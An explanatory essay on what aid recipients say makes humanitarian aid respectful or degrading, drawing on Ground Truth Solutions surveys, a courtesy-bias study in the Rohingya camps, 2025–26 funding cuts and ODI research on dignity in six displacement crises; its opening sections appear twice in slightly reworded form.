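# What aid recipients say makes humanitarian aid respectful or degrading

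## Humanitarian aid and how its recipients are surveyed

Humanitarian aid is the help that governments, agencies and volunteers give people affected by war, disaster or displacement, to keep them alive and meet their basic needs. Many recipients are displaced people, meaning that violence or disaster has forced them from home. They are called refugees if they crossed a national border and internally displaced people if they stayed in their own country.

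Aid can feed people and still humiliate them, and recipients are the ones who know when it does. Aid organisations once seldom asked recipients for their views, but by 2022 doing so had become common practice, as Shea and Sattler noted in *Listening is not enough* (2022). Tens of thousands of people have now answered. How reliable their answers are depends partly on how aid is delivered, because recipients see only the last stage, and partly on who surveys whom.

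### From donor to recipient

Most of the money starts with governments. A donor ministry typically pays a United Nations agency, such as UNHCR for refugees or the World Food Programme for food. The agency contracts an international non-governmental organisation (NGO), which often contracts a local group whose staff speak the language and know the roads. Nick van Praag writes in *Helping the Mediterranean* (2026) that international organisations often keep more than 30 per cent of the funds that pass through them. Defenders of the big intermediaries usually argue that nobody has the capacity to sign the thirty thousand contracts that funding local groups directly would require. Meg Sattler reports this argument in an interview, *Meg Sattler on Real “Accountability to Affected People”* (2026), but thinks donors could manage small contracts less closely.

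Staff in the camp or village first register people, recording names and household sizes and issuing some proof of identity. The next step is targeting, which means choosing which people or households receive aid. Those selected are supposed to learn the date and place of distribution, where they queue, show their proof of identity and collect the aid. Some weeks later, an interviewer may visit to ask whether the aid arrived and what happened to it.

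Aid comes in a few forms. In-kind aid is goods such as food, blankets or building materials. A voucher is a paper or electronic credit that buys only certain goods or works only in certain shops. Cash assistance is money the recipient may spend on anything. The mix varies widely even within one crisis. In the seven countries that host Sudanese refugees, more than a million people received in-kind aid in 2025 and more than 780,000 received financial aid, according to UNHCR's *Sudan situation* (2026). Inside Sudan, the figures were about 357,000 and 55,700, so over six times as many people received goods as money.

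Aid recipients meet the clerk who checks their names against a list and the workers who unload the truck, while the people who set the budget, choose the goods and write the selection rules work in a capital city.

### Interviews, surveys and experiments

Researchers learn what recipients think in three main ways.

In an open interview the researcher asks a broad question and lets people answer in their own terms, as in the interviews with displaced people in six countries about what dignity means to them. In a recent example from Chad, Ground Truth Solutions, an NGO that surveys aid recipients, and the aid agency Concern Worldwide held 24 individual interviews and 22 group discussions in four provinces to ask what makes aid good. According to Ground Truth Solutions' *I ask you to involve us* (2025), people kept returning to four things: meeting urgent needs in time, helping people live without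 aid, involving them in decisions, and telling them plainly what is going on. Open interviews are good at turning up concerns that a questionnaire might have left out, and the reasons behind them, but they can't show how common a concern is. The organisers' own ideas can also influence the results. The four themes in Chad, for example, closely resemble the questions that Ground Truth Solutions had been asking there since 2018.

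A perception survey puts fixed questions to a large sample and counts the answers. The best-known specialist is Ground Truth Solutions, which Van Praag founded and Sattler runs. Saab's *How frontline communities can drive a better and fairer humanitarian response* dates its origin to 2012. Its 2018–19 survey tracked progress on the Grand Bargain, a 2016 agreement in which donors and agencies promised more and better aid. Interviewers spoke to 4,971 people in Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Haiti, Iraq, Lebanon, Somalia and Uganda, by telephone in Somalia and face to face elsewhere. They selected people at random within the regions the crisis had hit hardest. They asked short questions such as "Do aid providers treat you with respect?" and "Does the aid you receive currently cover your most important needs?" Other questions covered safety, fairness, information, influence, life prospects and self-reliance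 (providing for oneself and one's family without depending on aid). People answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (yes, completely), and the interviewers followed up with open questions (Ground Truth Solutions, *Grand Bargain*, 2019).

Ground Truth Solutions changed its survey design in later rounds. For the 2022 ten-country analysis, which the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA) commissioned, it borrowed a method from customer research, asking people first whether something mattered to them, such as aid covering their main needs, and then whether it happened. It treated the gap between the two answers as the shortfall. Its 2025 guide, *What crisis affected communities need from a humanitarian reset*, pools more than 34,000 conversations held over two years in 12 countries. Sattler says the organisation's latest global synthesis draws on 14,000 people.

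These are large numbers, but they are harder to compare than they look. In Chad the organisation has asked the same questions for years, yet it warns that the results don't line up over time or between provinces, because the villages and the sampling changed from one wave to the next. A fixed question can also conceal how low a bar people have in mind. In 2022, 95% of cash recipients in Nigeria told interviewers that they felt informed about aid, and only 34% knew when their own payments would end. Ground Truth Solutions also argues openly for moving power from agencies to communities, so it has a stake in how people read its data. (Its figures are often less dramatic than its titles.)

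Interviews and surveys cannot establish causes. If recipients of cash feel more respected than recipients of flour, the reason may be the cash itself, or it may be that agencies hand out cash in calmer places. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets what, so any later difference between large groups can be attributed to what the researchers varied. They might draw lots to decide which villages get cash and which get vouchers, or which message comes with the money. However, an experiment can test only what it was designed to test, and no ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign people to be insulted.

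### Respectful staff, inadequate aid

In the 2018–19 survey round, people asked whether aid providers treated them with respect answered 3.8 out of 5 on average. But about half of the same people felt that the aid did not meet their most important needs, according to Ground Truth Solutions' *8 things affected people have to say about the Grand Bargain* (2019). Self-reliance scored lowest, with an average of 2.4, and 58% found aid "not at all" or "not very" empowering. Among Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh, only 24% thought that aid met their most relevant needs, and 43% said they sold aid items to get cash.

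Newer figures on whether aid meets needs are no better in most places, and they vary widely. In 2022, 58% of people surveyed in Ukraine said aid met their most important needs, as did 55% of cash recipients in Nigeria, compared with 8% of people in Chad. The 2022 analysis compared countries on needs, information, influence and openness about money, but not on respect, so it has no figure directly comparable to the 2018 respect score of 3.8. Chad shows the same split in the 2025 data. People there feel respected and able to give feedback but worry that aid does too little for their self-reliance, according to *Less of the Same*, a Trumanitarian podcast episode about that year's findings. On the related question of fairness, by contrast, 75% of people in Sudan were negative about formal aid.

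So what are people reporting when they say that staff respect them?

They may just be polite. Courtesy bias is the tendency to give favourable answers to an interviewer whom people connect with the giver, and the best evidence of it in an aid setting comes from the Rohingya camps. In early 2021 Miles, Els and Ramizova, in *The role of interviewer ethnicity on survey responses* (2022), compared what refugees told two sets of interviewers. They drew random map points in five camps, sent Rohingya interviewers to 717 people and Bangladeshi interviewers to 639, and had both groups ask the same 40 questions. Most people who spoke to a Bangladeshi rated food, health, shelter and education services good or very good. Of those who spoke to a fellow Rohingya, between 63% and 87%, depending on the service, rated them bad or very bad. Some 32% told Rohingya interviewers that they had seen a Bangladeshi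 aid worker be rude to someone in their community, and 2% told Bangladeshi interviewers so. On threats by Bangladeshi aid workers the count was 119 people against none at all. (The abstract finds significant differences on 36 of the 40 questions and the results section on 34. It hardly matters.)

This is probably near the largest effect that courtesy can have on survey answers. The Rohingya have strained relations with the Bangladeshis around them, and may see a Bangladeshi interviewer as part of the aid operation. Elsewhere the interviewer's effect is less consistent. *Who's Asking?* (Adida, Ferree and colleagues, 2016) found that people in 14 African countries answered differently when the interviewer came from another ethnic group, but the size of the difference depended on the question and the two groups involved. *Be wary of those who ask*, a large experiment in Uganda, paired interviewers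 and respondents at random. It found a minimal effect on many questions but a large one on political preferences, where the interviewer could account for over 30% of the variation. The Rohingya interviewers may also have pushed answers in the other direction. They had less survey experience and extra training in open interviewing, and Miles and colleagues could not tell whether that mattered. No outside record shows which set of answers was closer to the truth, although interviewing style seems a weak explanation for 119 against zero.

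Even if we take the Rohingya interviewers' figures as the honest ones, there is still a puzzling gap between how people rated the aid and how they rated the staff. Up to 87% of people called a service bad, while about two thirds did not report seeing a rude Bangladeshi aid worker. Courtesy had raised ratings of the aid as well as the staff, and arguably those of the aid more. Seeing rudeness isn't the same as feeling disrespected, so the comparison is rough, but I would expect a gap caused only by politeness to shrink much further once people stopped being polite.

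## Humanitarian aid and how its recipients are surveyed

Humanitarian aid is help that governments, agencies and volunteers give people during war, disaster or displacement to keep them alive and meet their basic needs. Many recipients are displaced, meaning that violence or disaster has forced them from home. Displaced people are called refugees if they crossed a border and internally displaced people if they stayed in their own country.

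Aid can feed people and still humiliate them, and recipients are the ones who know when it does. Aid organisations did not always ask them, but by 2022 this had become common practice, as Shea and Sattler noted in *Listening is not enough* (2022). Tens of thousands of people have now answered. How much can be concluded from their answers depends partly on how aid reaches people, because recipients see only the last stage of delivery, and partly on who asks the questions and who is asked.

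### From donor to recipient

Most humanitarian money comes from governments. A donor ministry typically pays a United Nations agency, such as UNHCR for refugees or the World Food Programme for food. The agency contracts an international non-governmental organisation (NGO), which often contracts a local group whose staff speak the language and know the area. Nick van Praag writes in *Helping the Mediterranean* (2026) that international organisations often keep more than 30 per cent of the funds that pass through them. In an interview, *Meg Sattler on Real “Accountability to Affected People”* (2026), Sattler says the usual defence of the big intermediaries is that nobody has the capacity to sign the thirty thousand contracts needed to fund local groups directly. She thinks donors could manage small contracts less closely.

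Staff in the camp or village first register people by recording names and household sizes and issuing some proof of identity. They then choose which people or households will receive aid, a step called targeting. Those selected should be told when and where to collect it. They queue, show their proof of identity and receive the aid. Later, an interviewer may ask whether the aid arrived and what happened to it.

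Recipients collect aid in a few forms. In-kind aid consists of goods, such as food, blankets or building materials. A voucher is a paper or electronic credit that can be spent only on certain goods or in certain shops. Cash assistance is money the recipient may spend on anything. The mix varies a lot even within one crisis. In seven countries that host Sudanese refugees, more than a million people received in-kind aid in 2025 and more than 780,000 received financial aid, according to UNHCR's *Sudan situation* (2026). Inside Sudan, about 357,000 people received in-kind aid and about 55,700 received financial aid, so goods reached over six times as many people as money did.

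Aid recipients meet the workers who check names against a list and unload the trucks. The people who set the budget, chose the goods and wrote the rules for who receives aid usually work elsewhere.

### Interviews, surveys and experiments

In an open interview the researcher asks a broad question and lets people answer in their own terms. The interviews with displaced people in six countries about dignity took this form. More recently, Ground Truth Solutions, an NGO that surveys aid recipients, worked with the aid agency Concern Worldwide in four provinces of Chad, holding 24 individual interviews and 22 group discussions about what makes aid good. Ground Truth Solutions' *I ask you to involve us* (2025) lists four themes that people kept returning to: meeting urgent needs in time, helping people live without aid, involving them in decisions, and telling them plainly what is going on. Open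 interviews are good at finding concerns that a questionnaire might have left out, and the reasons behind them. They can't show how common a concern is, and the organisers' own ideas can influence the results. The four themes in Chad closely resemble the questions that Ground Truth Solutions had been asking there for years.

A perception survey puts fixed questions to a large sample and counts the answers. Van Praag founded Ground Truth Solutions, which specialises in these surveys, in 2012, and Sattler runs it. It began from the idea, as Saab puts it in *How frontline communities can drive a better and fairer humanitarian response*, that recipients should be in the driving seat. Its multi-country round of 2018–19 tracked the Grand Bargain, a 2016 agreement in which donors and agencies promised more and better aid. Interviewers spoke to 4,971 people in Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Haiti, Iraq,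 Lebanon, Somalia and Uganda, by telephone in Somalia and face to face elsewhere. They picked people at random and aimed for samples large enough to represent the worst-hit regions. They asked questions such as "Do aid providers treat you with respect?" and "Does the aid you receive currently cover your most important needs?" Other questions covered safety, fairness, information, influence, life prospects and self-reliance, which means providing for oneself and one's family without depending on aid. Ground Truth Solutions' *Grand Bargain* (2019) explains that people answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (yes, completely), followed by open questions.

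Ground Truth Solutions changed the survey design in later rounds. For its 2022 analysis of ten countries, commissioned by the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), it borrowed a method from customer research. It asked people whether something mattered to them, such as aid covering their main needs, and then whether it happened, and treated the gap between the two answers as the shortfall. Its 2025 guide, *What crisis affected communities need from a humanitarian reset*, pools more than 34,000 conversations from two years and 12 countries. According to Sattler, the organisation's latest global synthesis draws on 14,000 people.

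These are large numbers, but they are harder to compare than they look. Ground Truth Solutions has asked the same questions in Chad for years, but it warns that the results aren't comparable over time or between provinces because the villages and the sampling changed between waves. Answers to a fixed question can also hide how little people expect. In 2022, 95% of cash recipients in Nigeria told interviewers that they felt informed about aid, but only 34% knew when their own payments would end. Ground Truth Solutions also argues for moving power from agencies to communities, so it has a stake in how people read its data.

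Interviews and surveys cannot easily establish causes. If recipients of cash feel more respected than recipients of flour, the reason may be the cash itself, or it may be that agencies hand out cash in calmer places. A randomised experiment addresses this by assigning who gets what by chance, so that researchers can attribute a later difference between large groups to what they varied. They might draw lots to give some villages cash and others vouchers, or to change the message that comes with the money. However, they learn only about what they varied, and no ethics committee would let them randomly select people for staff to insult.

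### Respectful staff, inadequate aid

In the 2018–19 round, people gave an average answer of 3.8 out of 5 when asked whether aid providers treated them with respect. Yet about half of the people surveyed felt that the aid did not meet their most important needs, according to Ground Truth Solutions' *8 things affected people have to say about the Grand Bargain* (2019). The average score for self-reliance was lower, at 2.4, and Ground Truth Solutions found that 58% considered aid "not at all" or "not very" empowering. Among the Rohingya, refugees from Myanmar who live in camps in Bangladesh, only 24% thought that aid met their needs, and 43% said they sold aid items to get cash.

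Newer figures on needs vary widely by country. In 2022, 58% of people surveyed in Ukraine and 55% of cash recipients in Nigeria said aid met their most important needs, compared with 8% of people in Chad. That analysis also compared countries on information, influence and openness about money, but not on respect, so it has no figure directly comparable to the 3.8 from 2018. The 2025 data show the same split in Chad, where people feel respected and able to give feedback but worry that aid does too little for their self-reliance, according to *Less of the Same*, a Trumanitarian podcast episode about that year's findings. In Sudan, 75% took a negative view of the fairness of formal aid.

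So what are people reporting when they say that staff respect them?

Aid recipients may give favourable answers out of politeness when they connect the interviewer with the giver. This is called courtesy bias, and the clearest evidence of it in an aid setting comes from the Rohingya camps. Ground Truth Solutions noted that a 2019 pilot had hinted at a problem there. Written questionnaires could not solve it, because only a third of households could read and write. *The role of interviewer ethnicity on survey responses* (Miles, Els and Ramizova, 2022) compares what refugees told Rohingya and Bangladeshi interviewers in early 2021. At random map points in five camps, Rohingya interviewers asked 717 people 40 questions, and Bangladeshi interviewers asked 639 people the same questions.

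Most people who spoke to a Bangladeshi rated food, health, shelter and education services good or very good. Of those who spoke to a fellow Rohingya, between 63% and 87%, depending on the service, rated them bad or very bad. Some 32% told Rohingya interviewers that they had seen a Bangladeshi aid worker be rude to someone in their community, and 2% told Bangladeshi interviewers so. On threats by Bangladeshi aid workers the count was 119 people against none at all. (The abstract finds significant differences on 36 of the 40 questions and the results section on 34. It hardly matters.)

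This difference is probably near the upper end of what courtesy can produce, since the Rohingya often have strained relations with the Bangladeshis around them. Elsewhere the effect is less consistent. Adida, Ferree and colleagues, in *Who's Asking?* (2016), found that people in 14 African countries answered differently when the interviewer came from another ethnic group, but the size of the effect depended on the question and the two groups involved. A large experiment in Uganda, *Be wary of those who ask*, paired interviewers and respondents at random and found a minimal effect on many questions but a large one on political preferences, where the interviewer could account for over 30% of the variation. The Rohingya interviewers may also have pushed answers in the other direction, because they had less survey experience and extra training in open interviewing. Miles and colleagues could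 not tell whether that mattered, though interviewing style seems a weak explanation for a difference of 119 to zero.

Even if people answered the Rohingya interviewers honestly, a gap remains between their views of the services and their views of the staff. Up to 87% called a service bad, while about two thirds did not report seeing a rude Bangladeshi aid worker. Politeness had been inflating ratings of the goods as well as the staff, and arguably the goods more. The comparison is rough, because seeing rudeness isn't the same as feeling disrespected. But if politeness alone explained the gap, it should shrink much further once people stop being polite.

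Fear may better explain why surveys find high scores for respect alongside complaints about the goods. A refugee who says a clerk shouted at her accuses someone who may control the aid list, whereas saying the ration is too small accuses nobody in particular. Shea and Sattler report that a refugee woman in Chad told interviewers people there kept quiet about abuses "for fear of being taken off the list". In their Syrian data, 92% of people who said someone had asked them for a favour in exchange for aid had not reported it. The most common reason was distrust of the complaint system (76%), and 59% feared losing access to aid. Those figures concern formal complaints. People may talk more freely to an outside interviewer, though they can't always tell who is an outsider.

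Low expectations could matter too. The chairman of a camp in Nigeria thought it improper to tell a stranger who had come to help what kind of help he wanted. A woman in Haiti said that the only right people had was to receive. Someone who thinks this way may rate aid workers highly just for not shouting. The 2022 method was meant to detect this, but its opening question asks whether it is *important* that aid covers people's needs, and a person can find that important without expecting it. In Ukraine, where only 49% answered that question positively, aid scored higher than expectations. But low expectations ought to raise the score for needs as well, and in most countries that score stays low, perhaps because a family knows whether its food lasted the month.

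The remaining possibility is that respondents mean what they say, and think the staff are decent but the system they work for is bad. The wording of the questions fits this explanation, since one is about how providers treat people and the other is about what people received. Survey results from Haiti also give it some support. In 2017 most respondents there said they did not feel respected, but a year later, when the response to Hurricane Matthew was better organised, most said they did. People apparently will rate respect poorly when they think staff deserve it. The Haitian results also suggest that feeling respected depends on more than manners, as do results from Nigeria, where recipients whose aid came when agreed were more likely to feel respected (a modest correlation of 0.37).

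On balance, the gap looks real and the respect score looks too high. Recipients' fear and courtesy probably inflate the score by an amount that varies from place to place, and researchers have measured this effect in only a few settings.

### People the surveys miss

A respect score also leaves out people who never received aid. Everyone in the 2025 Chad discussions had received aid in the previous six months. A woman in a Somali camp complained that agencies sometimes question people who benefited but rarely those who got nothing. This is a serious gap, because people an agency turned away may have the strongest views on whether it treats people decently.

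Surveys miss other recipients for practical reasons. The 2018 interviewers could not work in Paktika in Afghanistan or Middle Juba in Somalia. According to an article in Alternatives Humanitaires, telephone surveys in the Rohingya camps had an answer rate of roughly 30–40% because the network was poor and people who charge their phones from solar panels keep them switched off. Some people are tired of being asked questions. Sattler says many stop using agencies' feedback channels when nothing changes, and AIDMI (2024), an Indian disaster-management institute, cites a finding that some communities want more consultation while others find it invasive or embarrassing. Most of these omissions probably make aid look better than it is.

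### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Humanitarian aid has shrunk since most of these surveys were done. International funding fell by 20% in 2025 and by almost a third from 2023, to its lowest level in a decade, according to the European Commission's summary of the *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026). Cuts by the United States and Germany made up nearly nine-tenths of the 2025 drop. Agencies laid off thousands of staff. OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* counts 239 million people in need and aims to assist 135 million of them, giving priority to 87 million. Even that looks optimistic, because the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Alarming lack of funding for lifesaving aid in 2026* (2026) reports that only 30% of the money needed had arrived halfway through the year. The plan for Afghanistan had 16.9% of its funding on 24 June, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council.

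Less money means fewer recipients and a narrower idea of who needs help. In Chad, OCHA limited its 2026 analysis to the most vulnerable areas, which left out 17 departments and another 1.3 million people in less severely affected parts of the other departments. Van Praag objects that the new emphasis on "life-saving aid", such as food and basic shelter, sacrifices the longer-term help that most displaced people want. Self-reliance already had the lowest score in the 2018 surveys. The *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026), by the CHS Alliance, a network that checks aid organisations against a common standard, finds that community engagement and safeguarding (protecting people from abuse by staff) are among the first functions to be cut. Remaining recipients may now have more reason to fear losing their aid, and fewer people to tell if someone mistreats them.

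## What displaced people mean by dignity

Ground Truth Solutions' interviewers ask people whether aid providers treat them with respect, but let each person decide what respect means. The Humanitarian Policy Group, a research team at the Overseas Development Institute in London, spent two years asking people in six displacement crises what dignity meant to them and whether aid had upheld or damaged it. *Dignity and humanitarian action in displacement* (Mosel and Holloway, 2019) brings together the results.

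### Six crises and very uneven samples

The researchers held 247 individual interviews and 36 group discussions with displaced people, and interviewed 100 people from UN agencies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and NGOs. In Bangladesh and Lebanon, the group's own staff worked with local teams. Local researchers wrote the other four studies, which are shorter and appear together in *Dignity in displacement* (Holloway, 2019).

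| Who took part | Local words for dignity | Individual interviews | Group discussions | Interviews with aid actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghans displaced or returned around Jalalabad | *haisi-yath*, *wiqar*, *arzakhth* (Pashto) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh | *ijjot*, *maan-shomman* (Rohingya) | 75 | 11 | 21 |
| Colombians displaced within the country | *dignidad* (Spanish) | 6 | 4 | 5 |
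| Syrian refugees in Lebanon | *karama* (Arabic) | 59 | 14 | 39 |
| Filipinos displaced by the Marawi siege and a typhoon | *maratabat*, *pagadatan* (M'ranao) | 76 | 0 | 33 |
| South Sudanese refugees, mainly in Uganda | *twöit*, *kuga ba 'borik* (Kuku) | 25 | 4 | 0 |

Of the 247 individual interviews, 210 came from Bangladesh, Lebanon and the Philippines. The Afghan findings come from 24 people, 21 of them men, and a man did all the interviewing. The count of group discussions is slightly inflated, because in seven of them people who had already been interviewed commented on the first findings. In the two largest refugee studies, researchers found participants by canvassing and, in Lebanon, also through personal contacts, so the samples can't show how common each meaning of dignity is.

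Much depended on which word for dignity the interviewers used. In the camps in Bangladesh they used two Rohingya words, *maan-shomman*, from Sanskrit, and *ijjot*, from Arabic. The Rohingya, who are Muslims, prefer *ijjot*. *Dignity and the displaced Rohingya in Bangladesh* (Holloway and Fan, 2018) explains that the researchers wanted to know what people mean by *ijjot*, not how they respond to a translated Western idea. *Karama*, the Arabic word for dignity, has a more political history. It has been central to Syrian slogans, art and debate since the 2011 uprising, according to *Dignity and displaced Syrians in Lebanon* (Grandi, Mansour and Holloway, 2018). A Syrian who hears *karama* may think of rights sooner than a Rohingya who hears *ijjot*.

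Around Jalalabad, many people found dignity hard to put into words. One woman equated it with her name, family, language and religion, and concluded that everybody has equal dignity. Others thought that in Afghanistan today the rich have dignity whatever they do and the poor have none.

### Respect and self-reliance

Two meanings recur across the crises: respect from other people, and self-reliance.

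For the Rohingya, respect is mutual and shown largely through everyday conduct. An 18-year-old man in Nayapara camp gave the example of two people who bump into each other in the street and say *salaam*. People often mentioned the respect they owed to others before the respect they hoped for, and they wanted the same courtesy from aid workers. Better manners would not resolve the complaint of displaced Colombians, who saw international staff arrive with expensive vehicles, clothes and equipment and concluded that these people were making a living out of their misery. "We live like this to make them eat well and stay in hotels," one said. Mosel and Holloway connect this to Kant's principle that we should never treat a person only as a means to an end.

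Syrians in Lebanon and South Sudanese refugees talked less about aid workers than about the people they lived among. More than half of the interviews with Syrians contain an example of humiliation or discrimination by Lebanese people. South Sudanese refugees described racism, particularly in Egypt, and occasional violence that the police ignored. When Grandi and colleagues asked Syrians general questions about dignity, only a quarter of those they interviewed individually mentioned aid agencies, favourably or not. A woman in an informal settlement in the Bekaa Valley said that dignity comes from the people who are always around her, whereas the organisations are not.

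People who spoke of self-reliance most often meant work. Several Afghan men said their dignity depended on having a job and an income. A Rohingya man called earning one's own livelihood a big part of Rohingya identity. South Sudanese refugees in Uganda wanted to farm and enjoy what they grew, but the government had not allocated them farmland. Syrians preferred to speak of independence, which for them also meant using their training, but Lebanon restricts them to jobs in agriculture, construction and cleaning. A 25-year-old graduate in pharmaceutical science has to lie about her profession whenever she renews her residency as an agricultural worker. She described her fear and humiliation when an officer pressed her for her real job.

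Help from friends and family can hurt in the same way as official aid. A man in Tripoli, in northern Lebanon, hated asking his friends and family for support and put work above everything else to avoid it. In the Philippines, by contrast, helping relatives is a matter of honour, and most displaced families moved in with relatives. Whether relying on help degrades someone seems to depend partly on who provides it.

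Mosel and Holloway write that both meanings of dignity, respect and self-reliance, emerged in all six studies, but they also write, more cautiously, that almost all the settings related dignity to self-reliance. They give no counts. They include examples of respect from the other five crises but none from the Philippines, which had the most individual interviews. Their closest Philippine example of self-reliance is a wish to take part in rebuilding. Still, both ideas came up among Afghan returnees, Colombian farmers and Syrian graduates, which would be unlikely if the ideas were only local. The themes from the 2025 discussions in Chad also fit, although the organisers there asked about good aid rather than dignity.

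### Religion, rights, justice and honour

Beyond these shared meanings, people named whatever their own history had put at risk.

Rohingya and Afghans included religious practice in dignity, especially purdah, the custom of women covering themselves in front of men outside the family and staying mostly at home. Rohingya women described purdah as privacy and choice, often in the words "not being forced to leave the house", though an outsider may see it as a restriction. In Myanmar, officials had made them take off their veils at checkpoints and when they applied for marriage licences. But people disagreed about how much purdah mattered. Some Rohingya women said they would break it to work outside the home if that let them support their families.

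Such customs can change. Until the 1970s, women in one district near Jalalabad walked a long way to fetch drinking water, and nobody thought it undignified. People there now consider it undignified, probably because displacement has left families living among strangers from other provinces and feeling less safe. When an aid project put in a tank and pipes, one discussion group called the project the best example of aid that preserves dignity.

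Syrians in Lebanon also linked dignity to rights. Many told Grandi and colleagues that they would have dignity only when they had the same rights as Lebanese citizens. About three-quarters of Syrians in Lebanon had no valid residency in 2017. A young man in Tripoli said that if you try to report a crime, the police first ask whether you have papers.

Displaced Colombians spoke of justice, and of having someone tell the truth about what happened to them. The state gives aid only to people it has registered as displaced, but the label carries a stigma because many Colombians suspect that displaced people brought their troubles on themselves. The government gives those who return home a "letter of dignity" that recognises them as survivors. Many find it inadequate because the wording is general and the letter does nothing about their neighbours' suspicion.

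In the Philippines, people linked dignity to the honour and pride of their family, their clan, the M'ranao people and even Muslims worldwide. Many who needed help were too proud to queue for it. They had left Marawi expecting to be away only a few days and had not taken enough with them.

### Whose dignity it is

The Rohingya mostly described dignity as something a community has together. A community leader said it was possible "when we all have dignity as a community". Men said they gained dignity when the women of the family could keep purdah, and women gained it when the men could earn, partly because a woman whose husband earns does not have to queue with strangers. Syrians in Lebanon more often described dignity as belonging to the individual, but one young medical graduate said he felt undignified when anyone humiliated a Syrian in another town.

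Mosel and Holloway suggest that the Rohingya think of dignity collectively because Myanmar persecuted them as a group. That is plausible, but other differences between the Rohingya and the Syrians could also matter. Of the Syrians interviewed individually, 27% had a university degree, while fewer than 30% of the Rohingya could read. The Rohingya lived in crowded camps, while the Syrians were scattered across towns and informal settlements. Surviving village ties are a less likely explanation, since only 28% of the Rohingya interviewees still had neighbours from home.

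The researchers expected men and women to hold broadly similar ideas of dignity, and they report a clear difference only in Colombia. Women there associated dignity with character and personal worth, while men associated it with economic autonomy and taking part in politics and community life. They also saw the same aid differently. Women regarded food as an urgent need, but men took it as a sign that they could no longer provide. Women valued a shelter as security and protection, and men thought about owning land.

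This gender difference was found among 30 people, and the study design may have exaggerated it, because one discussion group consisted only of displaced men and another only of displaced women. The evidence that men and women did not differ elsewhere is also weak, since a sample with three Afghan women was unlikely to reveal a difference. Among the Rohingya, purdah mattered most directly to women and earning to men, which looks a lot like a gender difference. Mosel and Holloway do not count it as one, presumably because men and women each saw the other's role as essential to their own dignity.

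### Most and least dignified at the border

Holloway and Fan asked each Rohingya interviewee when they had felt most and least dignified since arriving in Bangladesh. Many answered both questions with the time of their arrival, when strangers fed and sheltered them.

The Rohingya interviewees had just fled killings and rape by Myanmar's army, and the Bangladeshis who helped them treated their suffering as if it mattered. A 27-year-old man recalled a local driver who talked the border guards into letting him through, took the family home, gave them a meal and then drove them to the camp. A 55-year-old woman said that her family had arrived "homeless and barely human" and that the warmth of the Bangladeshis made her feel respected. People stressed that their helpers had no obligation to help. Mosel and Holloway credit both local people and NGOs with the welcome, but the interviewees remembered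 ordinary Bangladeshis, and none mentioned international NGOs or UN agencies at the border.

The bad half came from the same meal. Accepting it meant recognising that they could no longer feed their own families.

The paradox disappears if dignity includes both respect and self-reliance, because the same event can make a person feel more respected and expose their loss of self-reliance. The pattern probably stood out more because the interviewers asked only about the period after arrival, to avoid making people relive the trauma. This made the border the earliest event anyone could choose and the one closest to what they had fled.

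Aid workers can do a lot to show respect, such as greeting people properly, listening to them and telling them honestly whether they can help. Rohingya interviewees said such treatment made them feel dignified. But recipients still depend on aid because they cannot buy food. To support themselves, they would need jobs, land or the freedom to leave the camp, which governments withhold. Bangladesh denied the Rohingya the right to work, and under 1% of working-age Syrians in Lebanon had a work permit. Ground Truth Solutions' surveys from the same period fit this account, with much higher scores for respect than for self-reliance.

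Rohingya who came to Bangladesh years before the 2017 influx had lived there with hardly any aid, so their accounts offer some evidence of whether aid itself damages dignity or only reveals damage already done by flight. One man said that in those days he could leave the camp, work for his food and come back in the evening, and that he had felt self-sufficient. After the influx he received more aid but felt he had lost his dignity, because the rules now kept everyone inside "like prisoners". He mainly blamed the confinement, and the queue for aid reminded him of it daily. Another man, aged 60, who had also arrived ten years before, remembered that early period as a struggle and said that more food and support had made him feel more dignified. Withdrawing aid from people who are not allowed to work would therefore leave them poor and still dependent.

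Some recipients avoid feeling dependent by seeing aid as something owed to them. One in six Syrians told Grandi and colleagues that aid was their right. A young man in the Bekaa Valley argued that Syrians had already paid for it, because their country used to tax them to support the UN and people in need. On this view, taking aid is more like collecting insurance than begging. But this view also puts pressure on agencies, because people who think the money is theirs want to know where it went.

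Mosel and Holloway recommend giving displaced people a larger part in designing and running aid where the law keeps them from earning. That would restore some control, which Colombians in particular wanted; they asked staff to stop making decisions for them as if they were children. But control over an aid project isn't the same as feeding one's family from one's own wages. Several aid workers in Lebanon recognised this difficulty, including a senior worker in Beirut who called free choice a paradox because agencies provide the aid and refugees receive it.

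### A prediction that failed

The results in both Lebanon and Bangladesh were the opposite of what the researchers expected. They had hypothesised that displaced people would find aid more dignified where they and aid workers meant the same thing by dignity.

In Lebanon, aid workers described dignity almost exactly as Syrians did, in terms of rights, respect and the freedom to choose. Many had thought hard about it, but Syrians still found the aid response undignified. In Bangladesh, none of the aid workers interviewed knew whether the Rohingya had a word for dignity. They tended to define it by what their own agency supplied, so for sanitation staff it meant a lockable latrine. Some agencies called refugees who carried supplies "porters", the word for Rohingya whom Myanmar's army had forced to carry its loads. Yet most of the Rohingya interviewed thought aid agencies made their dignity a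 priority.

Mosel and Holloway attribute this mainly to what people were comparing their situation with. Syrians had lost professions, free health care and free schooling. One man in Bar Elias saw no loss of his dignity, even during the war, until he left Syria. In Myanmar, the Rohingya had lived without citizenship and under restrictions on movement, marriage and the number of children they could have. In the camps, they could at least pray in safety. A fifth of the Rohingya interviewees declined to name a least dignified moment in Bangladesh, and many of them said all their time there had been better than life in Myanmar.

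Only 17% of displaced Syrians in Lebanon received cash from UNHCR, though nearly 70% of those registered were eligible. A fifth of the interviewees had never received any aid, and virtually none understood how agencies chose recipients. When people in the six crises judged aid, they generally cared more about how staff gave it than about what it was. They complained of long queues, badly run cash payments and decisions sent by text message, but cared little whether the organisation was local or foreign. An aid worker can share a Syrian's idea of dignity and still have no budget to help him and no power to issue a residence permit.

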